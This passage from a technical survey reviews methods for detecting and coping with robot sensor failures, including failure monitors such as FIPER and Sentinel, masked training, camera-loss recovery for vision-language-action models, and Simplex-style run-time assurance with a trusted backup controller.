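The new run must also come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. If the lighting changes or the camera lens gets dirty, the 51 runs are no longer interchangeable and the 5% limit may not hold.

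Even in unchanged conditions, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 50 runs an engineer might have collected. For about 28% of those sets, the threshold's actual false alarm rate is above 5%.

Small calibration sets also limit how low the target can be. With 10 successful runs and a 5% target, $k$ is 11, but there are only 10 scores. The lowest target that 10 runs can support is 1/11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues calibrated their real-robot tests with 10 runs, as did Agia, so any lower target in those tests has no guarantee.

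### What FIPER caught

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). To provoke failures, they used runs with altered object sizes, target positions or starting positions. They did 300 to 800 test runs for each simulated task and 20 for each real one. The last column gives the average alarm time, as a percentage of the maximum run length, for the failed runs that FIPER caught.

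| Task | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Average | 91% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER caught most failures early but also flagged about a third of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues say this may not be accurate enough for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

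These results use a threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover. It is set separately for each time step, so that only a small fraction of the calibration runs exceed it at that step. But different runs may exceed it at different steps, so the fraction that exceed it at least once can be much larger. The next table compares this threshold with two that do have the guarantee.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Time of alarm |
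|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |

Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, an average of 5.5%. Even the conformal thresholds had more than twice that rate of false alarms, probably because many of the test runs used altered objects, while the calibration runs did not. Römer and colleagues also suspect that it hurt to calibrate on the same successful runs used to train the predictor network, because the guarantee requires separate runs.

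Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms. With the separate threshold for each step, an alarm triggered by either condition alone caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. In FIPER's main results, the action score on its own caught 92% of failures with a 44% false alarm rate, so the check for unfamiliar readings mainly removed some of the false alarms.

Römer and colleagues gave every monitor in the comparison the window length and threshold type that scored best overall on these same tasks. The figures are therefore probably somewhat better than an engineer could expect on a new task.

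### Plans that contradict each other

Sentinel, which Agia presents in the same dissertation, combines two monitors and raises an alarm if either one does. One monitor, STAC, checks successive plans for contradictions. A policy might predict 16 actions, carry out 8, and then predict the next 16 from a new reading, so that the two plans overlap by 8 actions. If the first plan goes left around an obstacle and the second goes right, the policy may be failing.

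Because these policies are partly random, two single plans may differ for no important reason. STAC therefore generates many plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance $\hat{D}$ between the two sets of predictions for the same actions. With $\bar{\pi}_i$ for the earlier set and $\tilde{\pi}_{i+1}$ for the later one, the score after $j$ comparisons is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}(\bar{\pi}_i, \tilde{\pi}_{i+1}).$$

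A policy can also fail while its actions stay consistent, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, STAC caught only 44% of them.

Sentinel's other monitor is a general vision-language model, GPT-4o in most of the tests. It receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict of "ok" or "failure". Adding this monitor to STAC raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

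GPT-4o needs the video. In the box-closing test, it flagged every run when given only a single image, but 9% of successful runs when given the video. It was also slow, averaging 14 seconds per reply. Agia argues that this delay matters less when a robot stalls than when it behaves erratically, which is why STAC handles the erratic failures.

The table gives results for the simulated boxes of unfamiliar sizes and for a real robot pushing a chair.

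| Test | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Box | GPT-4o | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Box | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Chair | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Chair | GPT-4o | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Chair | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The chair test had only 10 failed and 10 successful runs. Catching all 10 failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 70%, and one false alarm in 10 successful runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

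The times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long detection took after something went wrong. Any alarm in a run that later fails also counts as a correct detection, even if the robot was still doing well when the alarm came. The same is true of FIPER's results. Some of the "early" detections could therefore be false alarms in runs that later failed for an unrelated reason.

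Run length also affects the scores. STAC's total can only grow, and a failed run often continues until the time limit, which gives the total longer to reach the threshold. Römer and colleagues found that running totals raised the alarm late and worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. On those tasks, a simple timer might do nearly as well.

FIPER's windows are supposed to avoid this, but its best settings used windows of 25 and 50 decisions. Runs of the chair task last at most 22 decisions, so on that task FIPER also summed over the whole run.

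The choice of window and threshold can greatly change a monitor's measured accuracy. Agia reports that STAC had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and on successful runs) of over 90% on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues tested STAC on Agia's published runs of the same task, but they used a 15-step window, averaged over several thresholds, and got 71%.

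### Signs inside the network

A monitor can also use the policy's internal activity. *SAFE* (2025), a detector for vision-language-action models, uses a very small network to turn the activity in the model's last layer at each step into a failure score. Unlike FIPER and FAIL-Detect, it trains on failed runs as well as successful ones. Each run needs only one label, for success or failure, so nobody has to mark when the run went wrong.

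Large models can attempt many tasks, so collecting failures for each one would be impractical. *SAFE* therefore trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. The experiments covered OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation, and a real arm with 13 tasks and 60 runs per task. The table gives the average AUROC in simulation, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
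|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, without memory | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| *SAFE*, with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance from stored activity | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Contradiction between successive plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| The policy's own action probabilities | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The "contradiction" row leaves out OpenVLA because it predicts one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans. The last row covers only OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The probabilities OpenVLA assigned to its own actions were barely better than chance at detecting failure, so a policy's confidence is a poor substitute for a monitor.

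*SAFE* had the best average performance on new tasks, but other methods did slightly better with π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO. Its main practical advantage is that it adds less than a millisecond per decision. Some competing methods must generate ten sets of actions, which made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

The version without memory adds up its score over the run, so long runs might score higher because they are long. The version with memory does not add up its score and did about as well. This is somewhat reassuring, but a network with memory could also learn to count steps.

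An AUROC of 0.78 means that a failed run scores higher than a successful one 78% of the time. If the scores of failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC would catch only about 29% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate.

The conformal guarantee doesn't help much here either, because *SAFE* calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and then used it on new ones, which is a change of conditions.

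#### Strong separation, frequent warnings

Mahato and Ren fitted their probe of OpenVLA's internal activity to images with a black rectangle, where it reached an AUROC of 0.972. When they applied it without refitting to images that shifted from frame to frame, as if the camera were shaking, its AUROC fell to 0.689. Some of what the probe had learned therefore carried over to a different kind of damage, but it lost most of its advantage over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5.

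The steps just before a failure are rare, so even a high AUROC is misleading. Mahato and Ren also report precision, the share of flagged steps that were in the period before a failure. Averaged over possible thresholds, precision was only about 35% on the images with a black rectangle, even though this test included only failed runs.

The probe averaged 3.32 warnings per clean episode partly because Mahato and Ren set the threshold at a level that 5% of steps would exceed. An episode has hundreds of steps, so most episodes should exceed it several times. Requiring two high steps in a row before a warning did not prevent repeated warnings. A conformal threshold based on the highest score in each episode would have limited the number of episodes with any warning, but it would have been higher and might have missed more failures.

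Some of these warnings may have preceded real failures, since OpenVLA often failed even on clean images. There were still too many for a person to check them all.

### How these monitors might respond to a broken camera

Except for Mahato and Ren's, these tests mostly changed the objects, their positions or the task, not the sensors, so how the monitors would respond to a camera fault must partly be inferred.

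These monitors would probably detect a black image. It looks nothing like the readings from successful runs, and it made the gripper commands erratic in tests by Suh and colleagues, so it could meet both of FIPER's conditions.

A frozen image is probably harder to detect. Because the image never changes, successive plans may be consistent, so STAC might not detect a policy that keeps pushing the same way. Random network distillation might detect the mismatch between an old image and new joint positions, since successful runs contain few such combinations. FIPER would still not raise an alarm unless the actions were scattered too.

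A model that judges progress from video might detect that nothing is moving, but its 14-second response time could be too slow to prevent the fast joint movements that can follow a freeze. Comparing successive frames would be much faster.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 1 run in 100 fails, and a monitor flags 90% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones. In 1,000 runs, it flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 50 of the 990 successes. Only 9 of these roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

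In general, if a fraction $f$ of runs fail, and the monitor catches a fraction $d$ of failures with a false alarm rate of $a$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{df}{df + a(1-f)}.$$

The table applies this to the example and to two of the measured results.

| Monitor | Half of runs fail | 1 in 10 fails | 1 in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 95% | 67% | 15% |
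| Sentinel, chair: 100% caught, 10% false alarms | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| FIPER, average: 91% caught, 35% false alarms | 72% | 22% | 3% |

Many of the robots in these tests failed in about half their runs, which makes the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be on a reliable robot. But a robot that fails only once in 100 runs probably works in familiar conditions, where the false alarm rate should be lower than in tests with altered objects. The last column may therefore be too pessimistic.

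The share of alarms that are correct changes when a sensor breaks. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, nearly every run with a frozen wrist camera failed, so almost any alarm would have been correct. But a monitor also runs while the sensors are working, and an operator who has dealt with dozens of false alarms may be slow to believe the real one.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a missed failure does and how much trouble a false alarm causes. Römer and colleagues give the example of a warehouse, where a misplaced object does little harm but a person has to check every alarm. In surgery or on a shared assembly line, an early warning may justify many false alarms.

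If 1 run in 100 fails and a monitor catches 90% of failures, its false alarm rate must be about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be real. Conformal calibration needs at least 109 successful runs to guarantee that rate. With exactly 109, it sets the threshold at the highest score among them, which may be too high for the monitor to still catch 90% of failures.

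## Training a controller to rely on the sensors that still work

Switching a robot off in response to an alarm can be unsafe. Cassie, a two-legged robot, falls over if its motors lose power mid-squat. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for policies that keep working with whatever sensors remain. Such a policy needs no separate backup controller for the faults it can handle.

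### Hiding sensors during training

An ordinary policy trains with every sensor working, so it never has to learn what to do without one. In masked training, software hides sensors at random while the policy learns. Skand and colleagues pick a random set of sensors for each batch of training data, hide each sensor in the set with a fixed probability, and always leave at least one working.

A hidden sensor reads zero. Zero can also be a genuine measurement, as it was for the balancing machine when upright, so the policy also receives a flag for each sensor. With $m_k = 1$ for a working sensor and $m_k = 0$ for a failed one, the input is

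$$(m_1 o_1, \dots, m_K o_K,\; m_1, \dots, m_K).$$

Skand and colleagues assume that the robot already has a separate way to detect which sensors have failed and set the flags, and they call this detection a challenging problem in itself.

They tested the method on a real Cassie, which walked without cameras. Four sensors measured the angle and speed of the shin and tarsus joints in the lower legs. Cassie had to walk 2.43 metres, which should take 9.7 seconds at the commanded speed, and turn a full circle, which should take 24 seconds. The table gives averages of two trials.

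| Failed sensors | Walk, ordinary policy | Walk, masked training | Turn, ordinary policy | Turn, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.96 s | 10.07 s | 25.04 s | 25.10 s |
| Left tarsus | 12.00 s | 7.75 s | 30.00 s | 25.80 s |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.25 s | Fell | 25.21 s |
| All four | Fell | 7.65 s | Fell | 25.37 s |

With two trials per entry, small differences in time mean little, but the difference between walking and falling is clear. But the ordinary policy was a weak baseline, because it had never been trained to handle the zeros it received. In simulation, Skand and colleagues also tried a network that predicted the missing value from the last ten states. This generally worked better than feeding in zeros but worse than masked training. They suspect that the network's prediction errors compound.

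In simulated arm tasks, the masked policy kept about 70% to 80% of its performance with only one of its colour or depth images left. Training took 72% longer on average, or 27% longer excluding one simulated walker. Masking can't help when the remaining sensors don't determine the right action.

*Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) hides random parts of a four-legged robot's sensor history during training. *From Faults to Features* instead uses masking in pretraining, before a model learns a particular task.

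### Filling gaps from memory

A policy with memory can also use what a sensor showed before it failed. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the four simulated robots that Hong used. Each sensor switches at random between working and failed. Each sensor also belongs to one of three groups, whose members might share a power line or a data connection, and the groups switch in the same way. A sensor delivers a reading only when both it and its group are working.

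If a working component fails with probability $f$ at each step and a failed one recovers with probability $r$, a component works for a fraction $r/(f+r)$ of the time in the long run.

| | Chance of failing per step | Chance of recovering per step | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual sensor | 1% | 90% | 98.9% |
| Group | 55% | 90% | 62.1% |
| Both | | | 61.4% |

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues give an effective recovery rate of 60% for their setting, but their formula gives 81%. The 60% matches the share of time a sensor works.

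A group of sensors that fails has a 90% chance of recovering at each step, so an outage lasts 1.1 steps on average and only one in ten lasts longer than a single step. At least one of a sensor's two most recent readings is available 95% of the time. The test therefore covers brief dropouts and provides little evidence about a camera that fails permanently. The policy also receives flags that show which sensors are out. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues call the problem sensor drift, but failed sensors read zero.

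The paper reports comparing eight agents but names seven. One is a plain network without memory. Three others (GRU, LRU and LinOSS) keep a summary of the past that they update at every step. A Transformer instead keeps a window of recent readings and learns which to use. The last two, GTrXL and UniTS, are variants of the Transformer. Each agent trained both with working sensors and with flickering ones, in eight separate runs.

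Every agent scored lower when its sensors flickered, but the plain Transformer had the highest median score on all four robots. The network without memory lost the most on average. The agents with a running summary beat that network only occasionally and by a small margin, and UniTS did poorly throughout, so memory alone was not enough to cope with the flickering. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that a running summary goes wrong when inputs arrive irregularly, whereas a Transformer can skip the gaps and refer directly to the readings it has. That is plausible, but all the agents used the same default training settings, which may have suited some of them better than others.

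When the sensors worked, the network without memory often scored highest, and the Transformer was the best agent only on HalfCheetah. A developer who expects few faults may therefore prefer the network without memory. The comparison also doesn't include a much simpler fix, such as repeating each sensor's last good value, so it is unclear how much of the Transformer's advantage when sensors fail such a fix would match.

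#### A bound on the lost reward

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward sensor failures can cost. At each step, the policy's action on the incomplete reading may lead to less future reward than its action on the full reading would have. Let $S$ be the sum of the sizes of these differences, with later steps counting for less. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S \le \mu_S + C_{\max}\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} + \frac{4}{3}\tau\ln\frac{2}{\delta},\;\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\},$$

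where the average loss $\mu_S$ satisfies

$$\mu_S \le \frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-\pi_i)\,\bar h_i.$$

The terms are:

- $L_\pi$ is how strongly the policy's actions can respond to a change in the reading.
- $L_Q$ is how strongly the expected future reward can respond to a change in the action.
- $1-\pi_i$ is the share of time that sensor $i$ is out, and $\bar h_i$ is the typical size of its reading, which is also the typical error when the reading becomes zero.
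- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, the value in these experiments, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100.
- $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss in one step, with every sensor out and every reading at its maximum size.
- $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the robot's motion and the pattern of faults no longer depend on how they started. Longer outages increase it.

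The average loss grows in proportion to $L_\pi$, which corresponds to the strength of the correction in the balancing example. So a policy that responds smoothly to its readings loses less when a reading disappears.

The limit on $\mu_S$ depends on the fraction of time each sensor is out, but not on how long each outage lasts. This matters for a walking robot, because one outage of a hundred steps is far more likely to cause a fall than a hundred outages of one step. Only the second part of the bound includes outage length, through $\tau$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that part reaches its cap of $100\,C_{\max}$ when $\tau$ is about 9 steps. For larger $\tau$, the bound is no better than assuming the worst possible loss at every step.

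Vogt-Lowell and colleagues estimate $\tau$ from the failure process alone, and their formula gives about 1.5 steps for their settings. But $\tau$ by definition also covers the robot's own motion, which may take much longer to settle. The proof applies to a policy without memory, so it can't explain the Transformer's advantage. The proof also assumes that the faults are independent of the robot's state. That can only be approximately true when outages last, because they change the robot's actions and therefore its state.

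### A gate between vision and touch

Legged robots on rough ground can see the terrain ahead and feel it through their joints. Vision lets them adjust their steps in advance and walk faster, but snow, vegetation and water can look like obstacles or not show up at all. Miki and colleagues built a walking controller for this problem in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022).

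A teacher policy first learned in simulation with exact knowledge of the terrain. A second policy, the student, then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only joint and body readings and a terrain map with deliberate errors, as a real robot would have no better information. To copy the teacher well, the student had to learn when the map was wrong.

The student combines the two senses with a learned gate. In outline, it calculates its internal picture of the terrain, $b_t$, as

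$$b_t = g(m_t) + \alpha_t \odot v_t.$$

Here $v_t$ is the information from the current terrain map, and $m_t$ combines the joint readings, the map and a memory of earlier steps. The gate $\alpha_t$ is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from $m_t$, that multiply the components of $v_t$. Values near 1 let the map information through, while values near 0 make the robot rely mostly on its joint readings.

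If the map shows the surface of deep snow as solid ground, the joint readings stop matching the map when a foot sinks in. The network has encountered similar mismatches in training, so it can reduce the gate and rely on the joint readings without a hand-written rule for when to switch. In field tests, the robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

Unlike masked training, the gate needs no flag, because contact with the ground provides evidence that the map is wrong. But the robot may have to take a bad step first, which is acceptable in snow and much less so at the edge of a drop.

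Researchers have since extended the idea. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) uses the same kind of encoder on two-legged robots. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* trains a policy to choose a route when its perception is compromised. When perception failed, the policy's success rate was more than 30% higher than that of planners with hand-written rules. In *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, Brunner, Miki and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in a walking controller's internal state and use it to make the robot move more cautiously.

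### Losing a camera in the middle of a task

Robot-arm models depend heavily on their cameras, especially the wrist camera. In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and an earlier version of GR00T on 18 tasks in simulated kitchens. They first ran each model with all cameras working, then repeated each scene it had completed, cutting off some or all of the cameras at 30%, 45% or 60% of the original completion time.

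MINT addresses missing camera views in two ways. The first is masked training, in which 40% of the training data lacks one or more views. The policy receives a flag for each missing camera and ignores that camera's image. The second is predicting the missing views while the robot works. If the wrist camera is lost, software extrapolates its view from the motion in the last two frames. For lost third-person cameras, which show the wider scene, a world model generates images from the robot's actions.

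The world model also predicts the wrist view, although that camera still works. MINT compares this prediction with the real wrist image to judge the other predicted views, which it has no other way to check. If the prediction and the real image differ too much, MINT stops using the predicted views for the rest of the run.

The table shows how many scenes each model could still complete after losing some of its cameras, counting only scenes it had completed with working cameras. The numbers are averages over the 18 tasks.

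| Cameras lost, and when | GR00T | GR00T with MINT | π0.5 | π0.5 with MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist, at 30% | 17% | 46% | 17% | 16% |
| Wrist, at 60% | 38% | 65% | 31% | 42% |
| Third-person, at 30% | 25% | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| Third-person, at 60% | 41% | 59% | 48% | 57% |
| All, at 30% | 5% | 15% | 4% | 12% |
| All, at 60% | 12% | 37% | 18% | 29% |

MINT helped in most conditions, but π0.5 gained nothing when it lost the wrist camera early. For GR00T, most of the benefit after an early loss came from the training rather than the predictions. A version that used the predictions but received ordinary extra training kept 29% of its successes after an early wrist-camera loss and 32% after an early third-person-camera loss. When all the cameras were out, the predictions made no difference.

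The training did not measurably reduce performance with working cameras. GR00T's success rate rose from 45.0% to 54.4%, but the additional training probably explains nearly all of the gain, because the version with ordinary extra training reached 53.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gain may have come from training with missing views, which could reduce reliance on superficial cues.

MINT also ran on a real AgiBot G2, with ten trials per task and condition. It did better than plain GR00T in every condition with missing cameras.

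#### Black images in training, frozen images in use

MINT relies on a flag that indicates when a camera has stopped. A frozen camera may never trigger this flag because it still delivers images. Suh and colleagues tested whether training on a more obvious fault also helps with frozen cameras. They retrained π0.5 with one camera's image replaced by a black frame in 20% of training samples.

Success rose from 22.0% to 94.7% with the scene camera black. Although the policy had never trained on frozen images, success also rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with the scene camera frozen and from 0% to 30.0% with the wrist camera frozen. The training may have made the policy rely less on any single camera.

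When one camera's image was black, the retrained policies gave more weight to the other view. Suh and colleagues tried to produce the same shift in the original policy by adjusting its internal weights without retraining. Success with a black scene-camera image rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%, so the shift alone doesn't explain the recovery.

Retraining made some of the arm's movements safer. When the scene camera was frozen, retraining reduced the share of episodes in which the arm pushed another object out of place from 25.3% to 6.0%. With working cameras, the share was 1.3%. In a policy without proprioception and with a frozen wrist camera, retraining reduced the share of steps with a joint above its speed limit from 2.93% to 0.39%, but increased the share with unintended contact from 5.91% to 9.98%.

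Suh and colleagues also tried replacing the model's internal encoding of the faulty image with the average encoding of normal training images, which needs no retraining. This raised π0.5's success with a black scene camera from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the arm displaced other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. The black image had made the arm move less, and Suh and colleagues suggest that the policy may treat the average encoding as a valid view and act on it. For GR00T, the replacement helped with a frozen scene camera but made performance worse with a black one. Using this method would therefore first require a reliable way to detect the fault and identify its type.

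#### Repairing the image

Another option is to clean up the image before the policy receives it. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a network on pairs of clean and damaged images to reproduce the clean image from the damaged one. The network adds 10 to 50 milliseconds per image. The table gives success rates for π0.5 on LIBERO tasks and for SmolVLA, a smaller model, on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks.

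| Damage | π0.5 | π0.5, repaired | SmolVLA | SmolVLA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 58% | 47% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 33% | 41% |
| Noise | 87% | 79% | 28% | 35% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% | 20% | 41% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% | 21% | 32% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 40% | 43% |

Repairing the images restored almost all of the success that π0.5 had lost to the lines. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues also say the repair helps with noise, but on noisy images it lowered π0.5's success by 8 points. It also lowered SmolVLA's success by 11 points on undamaged images and by 10 points on undamaged LIBERO images. They propose running the repair only when damage is detected, which would avoid most of the loss on undamaged images but again requires a detector.

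The network trained on the same five kinds of damage used in the test, and on one successful run of each task. Training on these scenes probably matters most for the black square, because the pixels behind it are gone and the network has to fill them in from what such scenes usually contain. If an object were in an unusual place, the repaired image might show it in its usual place.

### Leaving out the sensors that surprise a world model

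In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer and colleagues let the agent choose which sensors to use without any flags. Their agent uses DreamerV3's world model, which makes two estimates of the current situation $z_t$. One, $p$, uses only the memory of what came before, $h_t$. The other, $q$, also uses the new readings $x_t$. The surprise is the statistical distance between them:

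$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\right].$$

If the surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the other sensors. The number of combinations doubles with each added sensor, so the agent uses a shortcut instead of trying them all. It also trains with randomly masked sensors so that it can act on any combination.

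An agent with only one sensor can't switch to another. If the world model's error in reconstructing an image is five standard deviations above normal and cleaning up the image doesn't help, the agent rejects the image and acts on the world model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. Those predictions gradually drift from the real state, so this works best for brief faults.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested simulated driving and navigation with faults such as noise, glare, occlusion, jitter and delay. In their plots, the method generally scored highest as faults spread. With Gaussian noise, it roughly matched an agent trained on that noise. They also applied rejection to Cosmos, a model that generates video, which raised its average quality score on damaged input video from 0.755 to 0.810. This score measures video quality, not robot control.

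At least one sensor stayed healthy in every test that used several. The method would struggle if the surprising readings were the correct ones. If a pedestrian steps into the road, every working camera gives a surprising reading but a camera that misses the pedestrian does not, so choosing the least surprising combination could mean keeping the bad camera. A slow drift in a sensor's readings may never be surprising enough to trigger the search.

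### When coping hides the fault

The better a policy copes with failed sensors, the less its behaviour shows that anything is wrong. After masked training, Cassie turned a full circle in 25.1 seconds with all its sensors and 25.4 seconds with four of them not working. A supervisor watching the robot would have had little reason to suspect a fault, and a monitor such as FIPER might miss it too.

Noticing that a sensor has failed matters because another may fail later. Suppose a robot has two cameras and can work with either one, and each camera has a 1% chance of failing in any month, independently of the other. If nobody notices the first failure and the robot is serviced only once a year, the chance of losing both cameras within the year is about 1.3%. If an alarm leads to a repair within a day, the chance falls to about 0.008%, roughly 160 times lower. The policy copes equally well with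 the loss of one camera in both cases, so the lower risk comes from noticing and repairing the first failure.

None of these studies measured whether good compensation leads supervisors to overlook faults, or how often a second failure follows an unnoticed first one. The risk is inferred from the reasoning above, and its size is unknown.

Whether a person notices the failure probably also depends on the method. Masked training with flags, the agents in *When Sensors Fail*, and MINT all need a signal that a sensor is out, and the same signal could alert a person. Image repair that runs all the time gives no such signal, and a supervisor watching the repaired video would see a clean picture. π0.5 trained on black images gives no signal either, and it can sometimes finish a task with a frozen camera without any component detecting the freeze.

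A learned gate and a surprise-based selector fall between these cases. Both calculate how much to use each source, so engineers could log those numbers and raise an alarm when a sensor goes unused for too long. Miki et al. and Zollicoffer et al. used the numbers to control the robot or agent, so their results don't show how many faults such an alarm would catch or how often it would be false.

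## Switching to a trusted backup

A controller that can't do its job with its remaining sensors needs a replacement. The standard arrangement, called Simplex, pairs a complex controller with a simple backup that engineers have analysed thoroughly. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as summarised by Crenshaw (2008), describes a system that switches between a high-performance part and a high-assurance part. Engineers also use the broader term run-time assurance, because the protection comes from checks during operation instead of proofs about the complex controller.

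### How Simplex works

At every step, the learned controller proposes an action, and a checker calculates where that action would take the machine. If the machine would stay in the recoverable region, the action goes to the motors. Otherwise, the checker switches to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

The recoverable region is smaller than the set of safe states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it meets every safety limit, and as recoverable if, starting from it, the backup can keep every later state recoverable. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s has not yet crashed, but no backup can stop it in time.

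In the balancing example, the lean grows by 10% a step without control. Suppose the machine falls when its lean passes 1, and its motor can reduce the lean by at most 0.06 a step. At a lean of 0.6, the lean would grow by 0.06 in the next step, which the backup can just cancel. At 0.7 the machine is still upright, but the lean keeps growing even with the motor at full power, and it passes 1 after 15 steps. The recoverable region therefore ends at 0.6.

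The checker has to switch slightly earlier than that. In one step, the learned controller can push by at most 0.06 in the wrong direction, so the largest lean at which it can safely stay in charge satisfies $1.1x + 0.06 = 0.6$, which gives about 0.49. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common version of this rule, which shrinks the recoverable region by the largest amount the state can change in one time step.

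The calculation does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions, so a developer can retrain the network without redoing the safety analysis, as long as the motor limits stay the same.

The difficult part is finding the recoverable region of a real machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches: verifying the backup and the switching logic in advance, or simulating the backup during operation and keeping its most recent safe trajectory for the machine to revert to. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and shows that checking the backup during operation can replace proving it safe in advance. In one case study, the neural networks flying groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented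 collisions.

If the safe region is too small, the backup takes over when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this by using data collected at design time to construct a region during operation that suits the current context. Its tests ranged from simple simulation to a real platform with an imitation-trained controller.

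### When the checker gets the same bad reading

All these designs assume the checker has a good estimate of the state. If the checker uses the same faulty sensor as the learned controller, it can approve every bad action.

With the balancing machine's sensor frozen at 0.1, the true lean leaves the recoverable region at step 10, and the machine has fallen by step 13. The checker receives 0.1 throughout, which is well inside the region, so it never switches to the backup. Switching would not have helped if the backup used the same sensor, because the backup would also have pushed against a lean of 0.1 instead of the true lean.

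A margin can cover an error of limited size. If the reading is never wrong by more than $e$, the checker can switch at $0.49 - e$ instead of 0.49. A constant bias of 0.1 would then reduce performance somewhat but leave the guarantee intact. The error in a frozen or steadily drifting reading has no such limit, so no fixed margin is enough.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes the checker or the backup. A shared sensor failure defeats the design in much the same way, but without a crash that would reveal it.

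### Conditions for a sound fallback

Protection against bad sensing therefore needs more than a second controller:

- The checker needs a reference that does not share the failed sensor, its power supply or its view of the world.
- The backup must be able to work from that reference. A backup that steers by lane markings is useless when a camera fault triggered the switch.
- The alarm must come early enough for the backup to act before the machine leaves the recoverable region.
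- The system needs a rule for returning control that does not make it switch rapidly back and forth.

Most of these conditions appear in ASTM's drone standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Data count as "assured" when there is enough evidence that they are trustworthy. The complex controller may use any data, but the backup may use only assured data.

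A component called the input manager rejects values outside their valid range and compares independently measured quantities using models of how they should relate, much like the residuals in the heading example. The standard also allows voting among redundant sensors. Each of these checks can miss faults. For example, a slowly drifting heading passes the range check because it stays within its valid range.

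ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{F_i}$ the conditions in which backup $i$ can keep the aircraft safe. The system is protected only in

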